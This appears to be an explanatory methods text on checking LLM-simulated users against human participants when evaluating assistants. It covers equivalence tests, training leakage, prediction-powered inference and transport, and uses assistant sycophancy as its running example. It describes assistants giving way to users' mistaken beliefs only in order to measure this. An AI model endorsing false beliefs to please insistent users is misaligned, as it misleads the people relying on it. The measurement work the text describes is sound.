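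Suppose two assistants are equally sycophantic. Each gives in during 30% of conversations with insistent users, who account for a fifth of all conversations, and during 5% of the rest, so each has an overall rate of 10%. If one assistant's blunt tone drives away half of the insistent users, its measured rate falls to 7.8%. It looks less sycophantic only because a smaller share of its conversations are with the users it is most likely to give in to.

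### A paired study of one claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that assistant B is less sycophantic than assistant A. Before collecting data, the evaluator has to define "less sycophantic" precisely. For example, it could mean that B endorses users' mistaken beliefs less often than A by the end of a conversation. To find people who really hold such beliefs, the evaluator can give recruits a quiz and invite those who were confident in a wrong answer to discuss it with an assistant. The evaluator then gives each simulated user one participant's wrong answer and the reasons that person gave for it.

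Each participant talks to A or B, chosen at random. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had everyone talk to four models side by side. This makes comparisons more precise because differences between people affect all the models. But in a sycophancy study, someone who sees one assistant agree with them and another disagree will probably guess the study's purpose.

The evaluator should use simulators from several developers to see whether the result depends on one of them. Zhou and colleagues note that agreement among simulators can increase confidence in a result but cannot replace a check with people. The evaluator should also name the main simulator before seeing the human data, because picking the best match afterwards makes it look more accurate than it is. For example, if 20 simulators were all just inaccurate enough that they should fail, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing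 by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests that share participants are not independent, so the actual chance may differ, but the bias remains.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the human side of their study with separate groups of people. The agreement between such groups sets an upper limit on how closely a simulator can be expected to match people. The groups have to be large, or chance differences between them will lower this limit and make a poor simulator look acceptable.

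The evaluator should base the largest acceptable error on the developer's decision. Suppose that in 10,000 simulated conversations with each assistant, A gives way in 24% and B in 14%. If the developer would switch to B for any advantage above 5 percentage points, the simulation could overstate B's 10-point advantage by any amount less than 5 points without changing the decision. The evaluator records this limit before seeing any human results.

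### Why finding no difference does not show agreement

Now 300 participants talk to each assistant. A gives way to 20% of them and B to 12%, so B's advantage is 8 points, and the simulation seems to have overstated it by 2 points. The standard error of this estimate, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 3 points. An estimate of 2 points would not be surprising if the true error were zero, so the difference between the simulated and human results is not significant in an ordinary significance test.

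Finding no significant difference between simulated and human results is not evidence that the simulation agrees with people, because the study may have too few participants to detect one. With only 30 participants per assistant, the standard error would be about 9 points, so even an estimated simulation error of 15 points would not be significant. If finding no difference counted as success, a simulator would be more likely to pass in a smaller study.

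An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the error is at least as large as the tolerance. The evaluator has to show that the data contradict this in both directions. If g is the estimated error, δ the tolerance and SE the standard error, the simulation passes when

(g + δ) / SE > 1.645 and (g − δ) / SE < −1.645

A simulator passes if the 90% confidence interval for its error, g ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ, where g is the estimated error, SE is its standard error, and δ is the tolerance. Using 1.645 means that a simulator whose true error is as large as the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

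With 300 participants per assistant, the interval runs from −3 to 7 points. It extends past 5, so the study has shown neither agreement nor disagreement. With 1,000 participants per assistant and the same percentages, the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8, and the simulation passes.

Testing only which assistant gives way less often requires fewer people. With 300 participants per assistant, the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about 2 to 14 points. The developer can conclude that B gives way to such participants less often than A, but not that the simulation estimated the size of the difference accurately enough.

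The number of quiz questions also matters, because conversations about the same question tend to have similar results. The formula given earlier for panels of judges applies to the conversations about each question. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand conversations with one assistant provide about as much information as 290 independent ones when they cover 20 questions, and about as much as 833 when they cover 200. Using the same questions for both assistants removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison, but not the part caused by the difference between the assistants varying from question to question.

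Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to limit the cost. Evaluators can use simulators to compare assistants on a broad set of tasks, then have people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. The smaller set can work well for checking large differences between assistants, but it will often be too small for an equivalence test.

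Evaluators also have to make sure that participants write their own messages. List names bots and answers written with the help of language models as threats to online experiments. If a fifth of participants had a model write their messages, and those messages were just like the simulator's, a true gap of 10 points between simulated and human results would appear as 8.

### Changing observation, stakes and population

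The participants in this study are paid recruits who know that researchers will read their conversations and who lose nothing if they leave with a wrong answer. The evaluator can change these conditions one at a time and describe each change in the simulators' instructions.

To vary how closely participants are observed, the evaluator tells a random half that a researcher will read the conversation and discuss it with them afterwards. The other half are told that only a program will process it and that nobody can link it to them. Both statements must be true. People who expect to discuss the conversation may object less stubbornly, which would put less pressure on the assistant. All participants still know they are in a study, so the design varies scrutiny but doesn't remove it.

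To vary stakes, the evaluator gives every participant £10 at the start, and a random half lose it if their final answer is wrong. List recommends a similar comparison for surveys, in which people from the same population face a choice both hypothetically and with real money. He expects the two choices to differ most when the hypothetical answer makes people look good, as in questions about giving to charity.

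To test whether the population affects the result, the evaluator repeats the study with regular users of the assistant. The evaluator can't randomly assign people to be regular users, so this comparison may also reflect differences in age, education or interest in AI.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The simulated advantage of B is within the tolerance in every human condition | The simulation can estimate B's advantage for similar questions and participants |
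| B leads in every condition, but the simulated advantage is outside the tolerance | The simulation can rank these two assistants but not measure the difference |
| B's advantage shrinks for people with money at stake, but not for simulated users | The simulated estimate applies only when little is at stake |
| B leads only when a researcher will read the conversation | B's advantage depends on scrutiny and may not exist in ordinary use |
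| B leads among recruits but not among regular users | The claim applies only to people like the recruits |
| B leads in simulation, and the human results rule out a useful advantage | The claim is false for these participants |

Detecting such changes takes far more people than detecting B's overall advantage. If 1,000 participants talk to each assistant and half of them have money at stake, the margin of error is about 6 points for the change in B's advantage and about 3 points for the overall advantage. Even if an evaluator finds no significant effect of stakes, the stakes could still remove more than half of an 8-point advantage. Reducing the 6-point margin to 3 would take four times as many participants.

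Even the most favourable pattern covers only people who know that they are in a study. To learn about ordinary users, the developer would have to randomly assign them to A or B. There would be no quiz to identify mistaken beliefs, so a classifier would have to find them in the conversations. The assistant's own behaviour affects which users push back, so comparing only the conversations with pushback could mean comparing different kinds of user, despite the random assignment. A safer measure is the number of false beliefs that each assistant endorses per thousand conversations, with or without pushback.

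### When the simulator has already read the results

A simulator can pass a test because its training text included the answers. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call overlap between a model's training text and a researcher's test data *training leakage*. Leakage makes the model look better than it is when the model does better on examples it has seen and the researcher's examples are more likely than others to be among them.

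Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the direction of the effect in 95% of the experiments described in its training data and 65% of other experiments. If an evaluator tests it on well-known experiments, 80% of which are described in its training data, it will score 89%, but its expected accuracy on a new experiment is 65%.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to detect leakage. Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether bills in the US Congress had passed, and it was right about the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills had passed the House, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been more accurate. They found better evidence of leakage by giving the model the first half of each description and asking it to write the rest. It reproduced the second half exactly for 344 of 10,000 descriptions. Even if it had reproduced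 none, leakage would still have been possible, because a model can benefit from a text without memorising it.

Telling the model to ignore information from its training data does not solve the problem. When Ludwig and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. With financial headlines, a similar instruction increased exact completions from 60 to 73.

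The safest test uses a model whose weights are public and fixed, and data that appeared after the weights were released. Confidential data that have never been public also work. Ludwig and colleagues show that a random sample from a known collection avoids bias too, but only for conclusions about that collection. For example, testing a simulator on a random sample of published psychology experiments would show how well it predicts published experiments, including those described in its training data, but not how well it predicts new ones.

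The tests on new studies described earlier had mixed results. GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments is evidence against leakage, but the digital twins failed to reproduce the result of a new version of a classic experiment on default options. Success on new studies of one kind is therefore only weak evidence that simulations will work for another kind.

In the sycophancy study, the evaluator should write new quiz questions and record the simulated results before recruiting anyone. Even new questions may soon end up in training data. Ludwig and colleagues warn that developers may use data sent to closed models for further training, and anyone can train on the human conversations once they are public. A later simulator that matches those conversations very well may have learned from them, which is why Zhou and colleagues kept theirs out of simulator training.

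### A human study that tested a different claim

Ibrahim and colleagues used simulated users mainly to compare how often four assistants showed 14 human-like behaviours. Their study with real people was one of the larger human checks on a simulated evaluation, but it tested a different claim. It used only one of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with two opposite sets of instructions. One set told the model that it had feelings, a body and a personal history, and the other forbade it even to say "I".

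One study randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk with one of two versions of an AI system for 10 to 20 minutes. Participants gave the more human-like version an average of 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. A randomly chosen person who used the more human-like version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who used the other about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. People who used the more human-like version also described it more as they would a person.

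The study gives good evidence that the behaviours counted in the simulated test make an assistant seem more human to people. Evaluators need this evidence because the behaviours might otherwise make no difference to users. But the study does not show that the assistants behave this way as often with people as with simulated users, or that the differences found between the four assistants would hold with people. The two sets of instructions also differed so much that even a crude test could have distinguished the versions.

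Ibrahim and colleagues counted the behaviours of both versions in conversations with simulated users, but they do not report the same counts for the participants' conversations. They could have used those conversations for a paired study, at least for the two extreme versions. The comparison would need to account for length, since the simulated conversations stopped after five turns. It would also be limited to assigned topics, since each participant received one of eight scenarios, and participants could answer as they imagined someone they knew would.

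Their evidence that the simulated users were realistic has a similar weakness. Crowdworkers rated the simulated users' human-likeness at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the assistants in the same conversations, but they did not rate any real users' messages. A message can seem human and still differ from what most people would write in that situation.

A more informative test used three different models to play the user. Relationship-building remained the most common of the four broad categories of behaviour for both assistants, although the frequencies of individual behaviours changed. The broad pattern therefore doesn't depend on one simulator, but all three could still differ from people in the same way.

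The same number of participants could have tested the comparison between assistants directly. About 275 people could have talked to each of the four assistants under ordinary instructions, with the same automatic scoring as in the simulation. For a behaviour that appears in half of conversations, the difference between two assistants would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to check large differences, but probably not to rank four assistants with similar profiles.

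### What a study should report

In *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability*, List (2020) proposes that every study should report on four things that affect whether its results generalize: selection, attrition, naturalness and scaling.

A paired study should state how the evaluator chose the participants, tasks, assistants and simulators, and how each differs from those the claim covers. Matching a sample to the census is not enough to make it representative, because volunteers may still differ from other people of the same age and education.

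Attrition can skew results if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues studied 530 of the 1,500 people from their original project, and those who came back two years later may like talking to AI systems more than those who didn't. Simulated conversations can also go missing, for instance when a simulator refuses to play a distressed user. An evaluator who replaces them with easier cases without reporting it changes the population being simulated.

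Naturalness is how closely a study resembles the situation the claim is about. An evaluator can describe it by naming which design in the sequence the study used and going through Harrison and List's six factors. Readers learn more from "Participants role-played a customer for ten minutes, could not leave early and lost nothing if the booking failed" than from "we validated the simulator with humans".

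Scaling concerns what would change if the result were applied much more widely. A sycophancy study might involve a few hundred fluent English speakers in single conversations, while the released assistant serves people in many languages over months. Users may also teach one another how to make the assistant agree with them. Researchers should state which of these changes they tested and which they assume are harmless.

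### Consent in field trials

Ordinary users in a natural field experiment have not agreed to take part. List sets out three conditions under which the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of modern research ethics in the United States, allows researchers to withhold information. Withholding it must be necessary for the research, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and researchers must have an adequate plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, lets an ethics board waive consent under similar conditions.

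List argues that natural field experiments usually meet these conditions because they leave people's ordinary surroundings intact. He adds that companies and governments already impose untested changes on millions of people, so without a trial they would often make the change anyway and not learn its effects. This argument is persuasive when a developer compares two versions of an assistant that it considers equally fit for release.

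The argument is much weaker when the developer expects one version to cause harm. Ordinary use can also be risky, as when someone asks an assistant whether to stop taking medication. A developer who suspects that a new version encourages delusions should not give it to a random half of users to find out. If the harmful version is already in use, the developer can roll out a replacement to all users in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting. This leaves no user worse off than before, but delaying the fix just to collect more data would be hard to defend.

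Privacy also limits these trials, because measuring sycophancy involves analysing what people told the assistant. Automatic classification means staff read fewer conversations, but people may still object to an experiment on the advice they receive about their marriage. Developers could ask users in advance whether they would join such trials. This would respect users' wishes but bring back selection bias and some awareness of being studied.

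### When to repeat a validation

A validation applies to the versions of the simulator and assistants tested, and to the people and period studied. List makes the same point about field experiments, noting that a retailer's trial with customers in Atlanta in 2026 does not by itself show the effect on customers in Phoenix in 2030.

The simulator can change without notice. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. An evaluator using a closed model can rerun a fixed set of simulated conversations every month and repeat the human study if the results move by more than a limit set in advance. An evaluator using a model with open weights can keep the simulator constant.

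A simulator can become outdated even if it stays the same, because people change how they use assistants. Developers also need to check it against people again when the assistant changes substantially, especially after training against that simulator, or when they want to make claims about a new group of users or a more serious kind of decision.

Between full studies, a small continuous sample of human conversations can reveal slow changes. With 50 participants a month and a sycophancy rate of 20%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for one month but less than 2 for a year. The sample would probably reveal a lasting change of 10 points within the year, but could easily miss one that lasted only a month.

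## Combining many simulated results with a few human ones

A simulator that fails an equivalence test can still be useful. The evaluator can use the human conversations from the paired study to measure the simulator's error, then subtract that error from the result of a much larger set of simulated conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for averages.

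### Correcting a simulated average

Let a case be a task together with a description of the person attempting it. In every case, the human result equals the simulated result minus the simulation error, so the same is true of the averages:

average human result = average simulated result − average simulation error

An evaluator can run simulated users on thousands of cases, but can measure their error only on cases that a human participant has also attempted. Suppose simulated users succeed in 75% of 10,000 cases. On 200 further cases that both groups attempt, simulated users succeed in 74% and participants in 62%. The simulation overestimates human success by 12 points on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 75 − 12 = 63%.

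The estimate is one percentage point higher than the participants' own 62% because simulated users did a point worse than usual on the participants' 200 cases, which suggests those cases were slightly harder. The estimate therefore starts from the human results, and the simulated results only adjust it for chance differences between the 200 cases and the rest.

The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the evaluator must not have used the participants' results to build the simulator. If the simulator had learned from those 200 conversations, its error on them might be only 2 points, and the evaluator would subtract too little from the other 10,000 results. The user profiles in SimulatorArena would cause this problem, because they came from the conversations being matched.

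### How much precision the simulated cases add

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. With n shared cases and N simulated ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

where Y is the human result in a case and f the simulated one. With 10,000 simulated cases the second term is tiny. The first is small only if simulated users and participants tend to succeed in the same cases. Here are two simulators with identical averages on the 200 shared cases:

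| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 117 | 100 |
| Only the simulated user succeeds | 31 | 48 |
| Only the participant succeeds | 7 | 24 |
| Both fail | 45 | 28 |
| Correlation between the results (ρ) | about 0.6 | about 0.2 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |

The 200 participants alone would give a standard error of 3.4 points, so using the second simulator makes the estimate less precise than using no simulator.

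Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the N cases − simulated average on the n cases)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The variance is lowest when

λ = ρσ_Y / [σ_f (1 + n/N)]

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results. Substituting this weight gives a variance of

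(σ_Y² / n) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

The first factor is the variance with participants alone. When N is much larger than n, the second factor is close to 1 − ρ², so n participants with a simulator provide about as much information as n / (1 − ρ²) participants without one. The quantity n / (1 − ρ²) is called the *effective sample size*.

| Correlation ρ | What 200 participants are worth | Margin of error, compared with 200 alone |
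|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 238 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 312 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 556 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 44% |

The correlation ρ is between simulated and human results in individual cases, so a simulator can match the human average exactly and still have a ρ of zero. Its results would then add nothing, because the evaluator has only the 200 participants to show that the averages match, and can't know this more precisely than a sample of 200 allows.

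Weak prediction of individuals therefore limits how many human participants simulation can save. The digital twins described earlier had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the answers of the people they were modeled on. In the tutoring conversations of Dou and colleagues, simulated and human ratings of single conversations had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.38. If these rank correlations are a fair guide to ρ, 200 participants combined with simulated results would give the same precision as 212 to 234 participants alone.

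Better simulators can raise the correlation ρ only so far, because people differ by chance on the same case. If these differences account for half the variance in human results, ρ cannot exceed about 0.71, and simulation can at most double the effective number of participants.

Simulated results also vary by chance, which an evaluator can reduce by running each case several times and averaging. Suppose a single run has a correlation of 0.4 with the human result, and half the variation in simulated results is chance. Averaging many runs would raise the correlation to about 0.57, and 200 participants would then give the precision of 294 instead of 238. The evaluator has to average the same number of runs for the shared cases as for the others.

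### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to social science experiments. It treats human participants' answers as the standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. A calculation before the study helps researchers decide how many of each to pay for.

The gains so far have been modest. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35.

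*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three questions from American surveys, such as how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The tests used four fairly small language models and 100 human answers per question. Without correction, the four ways of simulating answers missed the true average by a mean of 35% to 86%. With correction and the best weight, the mean error fell to between 3% and 5%.

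Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 human answers. The simulation increased the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% at best. With the weight fixed at 1, adding the simulation was equivalent to losing about a third or more of the human answers. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, when human answers are limited, most of them are better used for the correction than for training the simulator.

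The method saves much more human labelling when the outcome is easier to predict. In one of the original applications, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies are spirals took 189 human-labelled images instead of 449.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for planning studies that combine human and simulated responses. In its example, $5,000 pays for either 1,000 people or 970 people plus predictions for 7,500 further cases. The second option is about as precise as a study of 1,900 people. But the example uses invented data, in which predictions correlate with outcomes at about 0.64 and 0.77, and assumes that each prediction costs one cent.

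Conversations with an assistant cost more to simulate. Dou and colleagues paid roughly $5 for a human conversation and ten cents for a simulated one. At those prices, the same budget could pay for 900 participants, a simulation of each participant's case and 4,100 further simulations. With a ρ of 0.6, this would be worth about 1,277 participants. With a ρ below about 0.28, the evaluator would do better to spend all the money on participants.

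To compare two assistants, the evaluator corrects the result for each and subtracts one from the other. Unlike a human participant, a simulated person can talk to both assistants without remembering the first conversation. Van Loon and Kanopka pair the simulated results from these conversations to cancel out some of the chance variation. In their example, this reduced the number of additional simulated cases needed from 20,000 to 7,500, but the study still needed about as many human participants as before.

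### How many people a simulator is worth

An evaluator may have no human results for a new question, only for similar ones. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose a method for this situation. They take earlier questions with known human answers and calculate a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each. When k is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the human average. As k grows, they narrow around the simulator's average and begin to exclude the human one. The authors choose the largest k before the intervals exclude the human average too often.

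This k, adjusted for some deliberate widening of the intervals, is roughly the number of real people the simulator is worth. For example, a poll of 24 people on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a simulator whose averages fall within 20 points of the human ones on 95% of questions is worth about 24 people. Generating a million simulated answers would not raise that number. In tests of eight language models on opinion surveys and school maths questions, the results varied considerably between models and subjects.

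This measure can differ greatly from the effective sample size in a mixed-subjects design. A simulator with accurate averages but no ability to predict individual cases could be equivalent to hundreds of people by Huang and colleagues' measure, yet add nothing to a mixed-subjects study. A simulator that always overstates success by 20 points could be equivalent to very few people by their measure, yet add a lot to a mixed-subjects study.

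The two methods also rely on different assumptions. Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires the new question to resemble the old ones, and it holds on average across questions, not for each one. Training an assistant against the simulator would break that resemblance. In a mixed-subjects design, human participants would use that assistant, so the evaluator would measure the simulator's new error directly.

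### Using simulated results without correction

Many researchers skip the correction and use a simulator alone once they have shown that it resembles people in one study. Hullman and colleagues found that the evidence for this resemblance varies. Some studies show that simulated and human effects go in the same direction, while others show that readers can't tell simulated answers from human ones. They argue that no such evidence can rule out systematic error in the next study.

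Ludwig and colleagues derived two conditions that must hold before a researcher can treat simulated results as human ones. There must be no training leakage, and the simulator's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. Suppose assistants A and B each fail in 20% of conversations, and a simulated judge classifies 90% of each assistant's conversations correctly. If all its mistakes with A are missed failures and all its mistakes with B are false alarms, the measured failure rates will be 10% for A and 30% for B. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar demonstration in which labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

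The error can also change direction between settings. Simulated effects were about twice the real size in the archive of survey experiments described earlier, but in Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o mini's predictions of clicks on news headlines recovered 39% of the real effect.

Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulation for exploring ideas that researchers will then test on people, though it can be a poor way to choose which ideas to test. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, the language models reproduced up to 81% of the significant main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had not. A model with both rates would find significant effects about as often whether or not they were real, so its results would give a researcher almost no help in telling the two apart. Some of the human studies may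 have been too small to detect real effects, in which case the 83% figure would overstate how often the models were wrong.

They also object to the correction itself, because by the time researchers have enough human data to estimate the simulator's error well, those data may already answer the question. This is nearly always true when ρ is 0.2. Mixed-subjects designs are more useful when participants are expensive and a small gain in precision could change a decision.

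### Whose results the corrected estimate describes

The correction assumes that the shared cases are a random sample of the cases the evaluator wants to know about. If participants attempt only easy tasks, where the simulation error is 5 points, the evaluator will report 70% instead of 63%. The evaluator can still choose more hard tasks than easy ones if they know each task's chance of being chosen and weight its result by the inverse of that chance.

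Like any paired study, the correction covers only the assistant that participants used.

Even a perfect random sample of tasks doesn't remove the difference between the lab and the field. The 63% estimates how often participants would succeed if they attempted all the cases. If ordinary users succeed only 55% of the time, a larger study will narrow the interval, but the estimate will still be too high for ordinary users.

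Simulated judges can avoid this gap when they assess real conversations. Suppose a classifier finds sycophancy in 9% of 38,000 conversations with ordinary users. Human reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and find it in 6.5%, while the classifier finds it in 8.5% of the same 1,000. Subtracting the classifier's two-point overestimate gives a corrected rate of 7%, which applies to ordinary use because all the conversations came from ordinary users. Simulated judgments may also replace more human work here, since Hullman and colleagues expect predictions to help more with labelling text than with forecasting behaviour. If ρ were 0.8, the estimate would be about as precise as one from nearly 2,800 human-reviewed conversations alone.

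### Reweighting and transport

When the human cases come from participants, reweighting can remove some of the lab-field gap. Suppose 80% of participants are experienced AI users, who succeed in 67% of cases, and the other 20% are newcomers, who succeed in 42%. The overall success rate is 62%. If half of ordinary users are newcomers, the evaluator gives each newcomer a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each experienced participant a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the success rate to 54.5%. In a mixed-subjects study, the evaluator weights the simulation errors the same way and gives the simulated cases the same even mix of newcomers and experienced users.

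Unequal weights reduce precision because the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Here the 200 participants provide about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones. A simulator with a ρ of 0.6 would make up for this loss but would not improve precision beyond that.

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, reweighting requires that the evaluator know the weights and that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of results in both settings. The sample must also include every kind of person in the target population, because weighting cannot make up for a group with no participants. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes and remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct. This gives some protection against mistakes in the weights, but it doesn't correct for relevant differences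 that nobody recorded.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2015) provides a way to work out when such adjustments are enough. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every variable that may work differently in the two settings. Rules for reading the diagram then show whether the researcher can use the available data to *transport* a result, meaning convert it into a valid result for the new setting. They also show which measurements that would take.

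For example, an assistant may give way more often when users push back, and ordinary users may push back more than participants do. Let x be the assistant, y the event that it gives way, and z whether the user pushes back. If the diagram allows it, the rate in the field is

P_field(y | x) = Σ_z P_lab(y | x, z) × P_field(z | x)

Suppose the assistant gives way in 30% of conversations with pushback and 5% of conversations without it. If participants push back in 20% of conversations, the assistant gives way in 10% overall. If chat logs show that ordinary users push back in 40%, the transported rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The evaluator only has to measure pushback in the logs and doesn't have to judge whether the assistant was right to give way.

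This calculation is valid only if pushback accounts for every relevant difference between the settings. If ordinary users also argue about more personal subjects, and the assistant gives way more easily on those, the evaluator has to measure how personal the subject is too. Scrutiny is harder to adjust for because every participant knows about the study. If this knowledge directly affects the result, the data include no unobserved people to whom the evaluator could give more weight.

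The researcher draws the diagram using their own judgement, and laboratory data cannot show that it includes everything important. For example, Allcott's forecasts of electricity savings were too high because his data left out some of the differences between sites.
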